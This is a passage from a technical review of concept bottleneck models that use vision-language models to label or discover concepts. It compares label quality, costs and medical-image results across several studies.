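Every model trained using a VLM matched or beat the standard CBM at the task but had much worse concepts. The label-free CBM got almost every answer right, but a user would learn little about the face from its explanation.

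On Shapes3d and CUB, the label-free CBM also came close to the standard CBM on the task but predicted concepts much worse. On Shapes3d, it had a task F1 of 0.96 and a concept AUC of 0.31, compared with 0.99 for both in the standard CBM. On CUB, its task F1 was 0.68, against 0.69 for the standard CBM, and its concept AUC was 0.25, against 0.91.

These AUC values look more like areas under a precision-recall curve than areas under the ROC curve, which is how Debole and colleagues describe them. Guessing gives an ROC area of 0.5, so a score of 0.25 would mean that the model systematically ranks birds without a feature above birds that have it, which is implausible across 112 concepts. Under a precision-recall curve, guessing scores the share of labels that are "present", which is about 0.20 on CUB and exactly 5 in 42, or about 0.12, on Shapes3d. If so, the label-free CBM's concepts on CUB are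 slightly better than guesses instead of much worse. The gap to the standard CBM is large under either reading.

Low leakage scores can also be misleading. On CUB, all the models trained on machine-made labels scored 0.01 or 0.02. But the measure only registers leakage when predicted concepts identify the class better than the true labels do, and CUB's true labels already identify the species almost perfectly. Debole and colleagues also warn that a model with poor task accuracy tends to show little leakage.

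The paper's abstract states that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but its analysis found strong correlations for two of the quality measures. Across 75 trained models, the rank correlation of concept AUC was 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. Task performance was not a reliable guide to concept quality, since models that performed better on the task tended to have better concepts on Shapes3d but worse ones on CelebA.

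### CLIP and the colour of the whole bird

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already reported CLIP's weakness. It used CLIP's similarity scores as concepts for three datasets. On CUB, task accuracy was 75.8% and concept accuracy was 24.4%. On AwA2, which contains animal images, they were 90.1% and 49.0%. The paper does not explain how it calculated concept accuracy from the scores. This measure cannot be the usual share of correct yes-or-no labels, because a model that always predicted "absent" would then easily outscore CLIP. These percentages are therefore not comparable with those in other studies.

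CLIP tended to attribute a bird's main colour to its other parts as well, so a mostly yellow bird with black wings might get a high score for "yellow wing". Such errors recur across a species, so a majority vote will not remove them. A CBM trained on these labels can predict "yellow wing" best from the colour of the whole bird, so it would learn to use the wrong region.

Selvaraj and colleagues' remedy keeps CLIP's scores and adds a correction to each. A small trainable layer computes the correction from the image features, and three losses train the model together:

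1. The concept loss compares the corrected scores with human labels for the few images that have them.
2. The contrastive loss makes the scores of two images of the same class similar, and those of images from different classes dissimilar. This spreads the effect of the few labels to the unlabeled images.
3. The task loss trains the label predictor.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, CLIP alone | Concept accuracy, with correction | Task accuracy, CLIP alone | Task accuracy, with correction |
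|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 24.4% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| AwA2 | 49.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 58.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% |

The contrastive loss may suit class-level labels too well, because it rewards the model for giving every bird of a species the same concept scores, whether or not the feature is visible. The result on blood cells is therefore better evidence, since those labels describe individual images. Using a version of CLIP trained on pathology images, the method raised attribute accuracy on blood cells from 42.6% to 64.2%, while an ordinary image network reached 66.1%. VH-CBM, the Gaussian-process model by Debole and colleagues, also combines a VLM with a few human labels.

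### Twenty-five photographs at a time

De Santis and colleagues used a much stronger annotator, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. To save money, they showed it 25 images at once in a 5 × 5 grid and asked which contained the concept. A second grid held 25 reference images of the concept. They labeled about 1,000 images per concept this way and left the remaining labels blank, so those labels had no effect on training.

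They checked the method against the crowd workers' original labels for individual CUB photographs, using 25 photographs for each of 293 attributes.

| How GPT-4.1 saw the photographs | Agreement with the crowd worker |
|---|---|
| Grid of 25, no reference images | 65.9% |
| Grid of 25, with reference images | 69.5% |
| One at a time, with reference images | 74.0% |

These percentages are hard to judge because De Santis and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 photographs had the attribute. If half did, guessing would score 50%. If the attribute was as rare as in the whole dataset, always answering "absent" would score well above 74%. The reference answers also came from one untrained person, so some of the disagreements must be that person's mistakes, and a perfect annotator would score below 100%. The differences between the rows are more reliable, and they show that the model made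 more mistakes when it had to inspect many images together.

Another test by De Santis and colleagues gives an error rate that is easier to interpret. They replaced 5 of the 25 reference images with pictures of a different concept, to see whether GPT-4.1 would start reporting that concept instead. It mostly did not, but it reported the requested concept in about 20% of the ordinary photographs that the crowd worker had labeled as lacking it. At that rate, the false "present" labels for a rare concept would outnumber the true ones, as they do with random flips. De Santis and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing images to label so that about half are likely to show the concept.

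Labeling cost $0.14 per concept, or about 0.014 cents per label. On the earlier assumptions, a crowd worker's label costs about 3.2 cents, more than 200 times as much. At the grid price, labeling all 1.3 million combinations of photograph and concept in CUB would cost about $185. Asking about one image at a time would cost 25 times as much, roughly $4,600, which is still far below the $42,000 estimated earlier for crowd workers. For De Santis and colleagues' 2,648 ImageNet concepts, asking about one image at a time would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250, and they decided against it.

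When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, a large open model, as the annotator, concept AUC on CUB fell from 0.90 to 0.74. Task accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%, so a developer who checked only task accuracy would hardly have noticed. But each AUC measures how well a CBM reproduces its own annotator's labels, so an annotator that consistently made the same mistake would still score well.

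### Medical images

Expert labels cost the most in medicine, where the evidence on whether VLMs can replace them is mixed. *CBVLM* (2025) tested large VLMs on medical concepts without training them, giving them at most four labeled examples with each question. The VLMs detected concepts better than a trained CBM on every dataset except the seven-point skin set, even when the examples came from a pool of only 10% of the training images. On the skin set, the trained CBM did better even when the pool contained every training image. With four examples, general-purpose VLMs usually did better than medical ones.

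The models had trouble with rare findings. One chest X-ray concept appeared in only four images of its dataset, and no model detected it in any of them. Specialists' labels are most useful for such findings, because a model has few other ways to learn what they look like.

*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for breast images. BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text, detected concepts better than a CBM trained only on concept labels, and a CLIP model trained on general web data did better still. This suggests that broad training can compensate for a lack of medical specialisation, but because the comparison is only between models, it does not show that any of them matches a radiologist.

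*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on 78 cases that three dermatologists had each assessed. Each dermatologist was held out in turn, and that person and each model were compared with the other two. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked the other two dermatologists' leading diagnosis first in 29.1% of comparisons, and the held-out dermatologist did so in 28.6%. On a looser test, which counted a match if any suggested diagnosis appeared on either colleague's list, the dermatologist scored 74.4% and the model 68.4%.

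The test covers diagnoses rather than concepts, and a model could recognise a disease from its overall appearance without being able to identify scale or a plaque. The test does show that expert labels can be inconsistent, since three certified specialists often disagreed about the same photographs, although the 78 cases were harder than average. Where experts disagree this much about concepts too, a VLM's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence about its quality.

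Dolphin and Knowles also asked the models to rate their confidence and found that the ratings were too high and barely related to the difficulty of the case. A developer who wants a VLM to label everything and a specialist to check only the doubtful labels would therefore need another way to find those labels, such as comparing several models.

### When no expert chooses the concepts

A VLM that labels images using a doctor's list of concepts replaces only part of the doctor's work, because the doctor still writes the list. Many recent methods also generate the list automatically. When asked for features that distinguish bird species, a language model has proposed "loud, rasping voice", which a photograph can't show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is a property of diamond. Debole and colleagues found that both concepts remained after the original methods had filtered their lists. For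 skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show either.

Better filtering can remove such absurdities. *VIGOR* (2026) tests whether multimodal models give correct visual reasons for their answers. It kept a candidate concept only if at least two of three language models accepted it. GPT-5.4 then checked each image for concepts from the final list of 3,011 that the existing labels had missed.

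De Santis and colleagues derive concepts from a trained image network instead of guessing which ones might be useful. They use a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal features into a set of patterns, only a few of which are active for any image. GPT-4.1 names each pattern after seeing ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and then labels images for the named concept. One name it gave for melanoma was "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders", followed by a remark about pigmentation. A dermatologist would normally judge colour, border and symmetry separately. If the description is wrong only about the border, it is unclear what value she should enter for the whole concept.

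*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no concept labels. It also starts from the patterns of a sparse autoencoder. It adds them to the CBM one at a time, choosing the pattern that best explains where the current CBM still differs from an ordinary classifier, called the teacher. The chosen patterns are named last, and an automated agent can propose the names by generating or editing images and observing what activates each pattern. On six image datasets, the resulting CBMs came within about two points of the teacher's accuracy or exceeded it, mostly with far fewer concepts than earlier methods.

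The main limitation, which Stammer and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method selects concepts because they help to imitate the teacher. If the teacher identifies melanoma from a ruler beside the lesion, "ruler" becomes a concept. A person who reads the list may notice the shortcut, and Stammer and colleagues still want a human to check every name. This is practical for a few dozen concepts, but on skin lesions, their hardest image dataset, the CBM needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

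The method also discards candidates that appear in too few of the difficult images. It could therefore drop a rare warning sign that matters to doctors, whereas an expert's list would include it. The seven-point set, for example, includes its criteria because dermatologists associate them with melanoma, not because they are the easiest way to reproduce a network's predictions.

Without an agreed list of concepts, there are also no reference labels, so concept accuracy can't be measured. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) instead showed participants, mostly students, an image with explanations from two CBMs and asked them to choose the more useful one or call it a tie. Three people judged each pair, and all three agreed in only 31% of 900 comparisons. A panel of five small VLMs reproduced 71% of the clear human preferences, compared with 50% for random ranking, and 83% of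 the unanimous ones.

A panel of vision-language models can rank explanations cheaply, but it receives only the picture and the listed concepts, with no information about which part of the picture each concept prediction came from.
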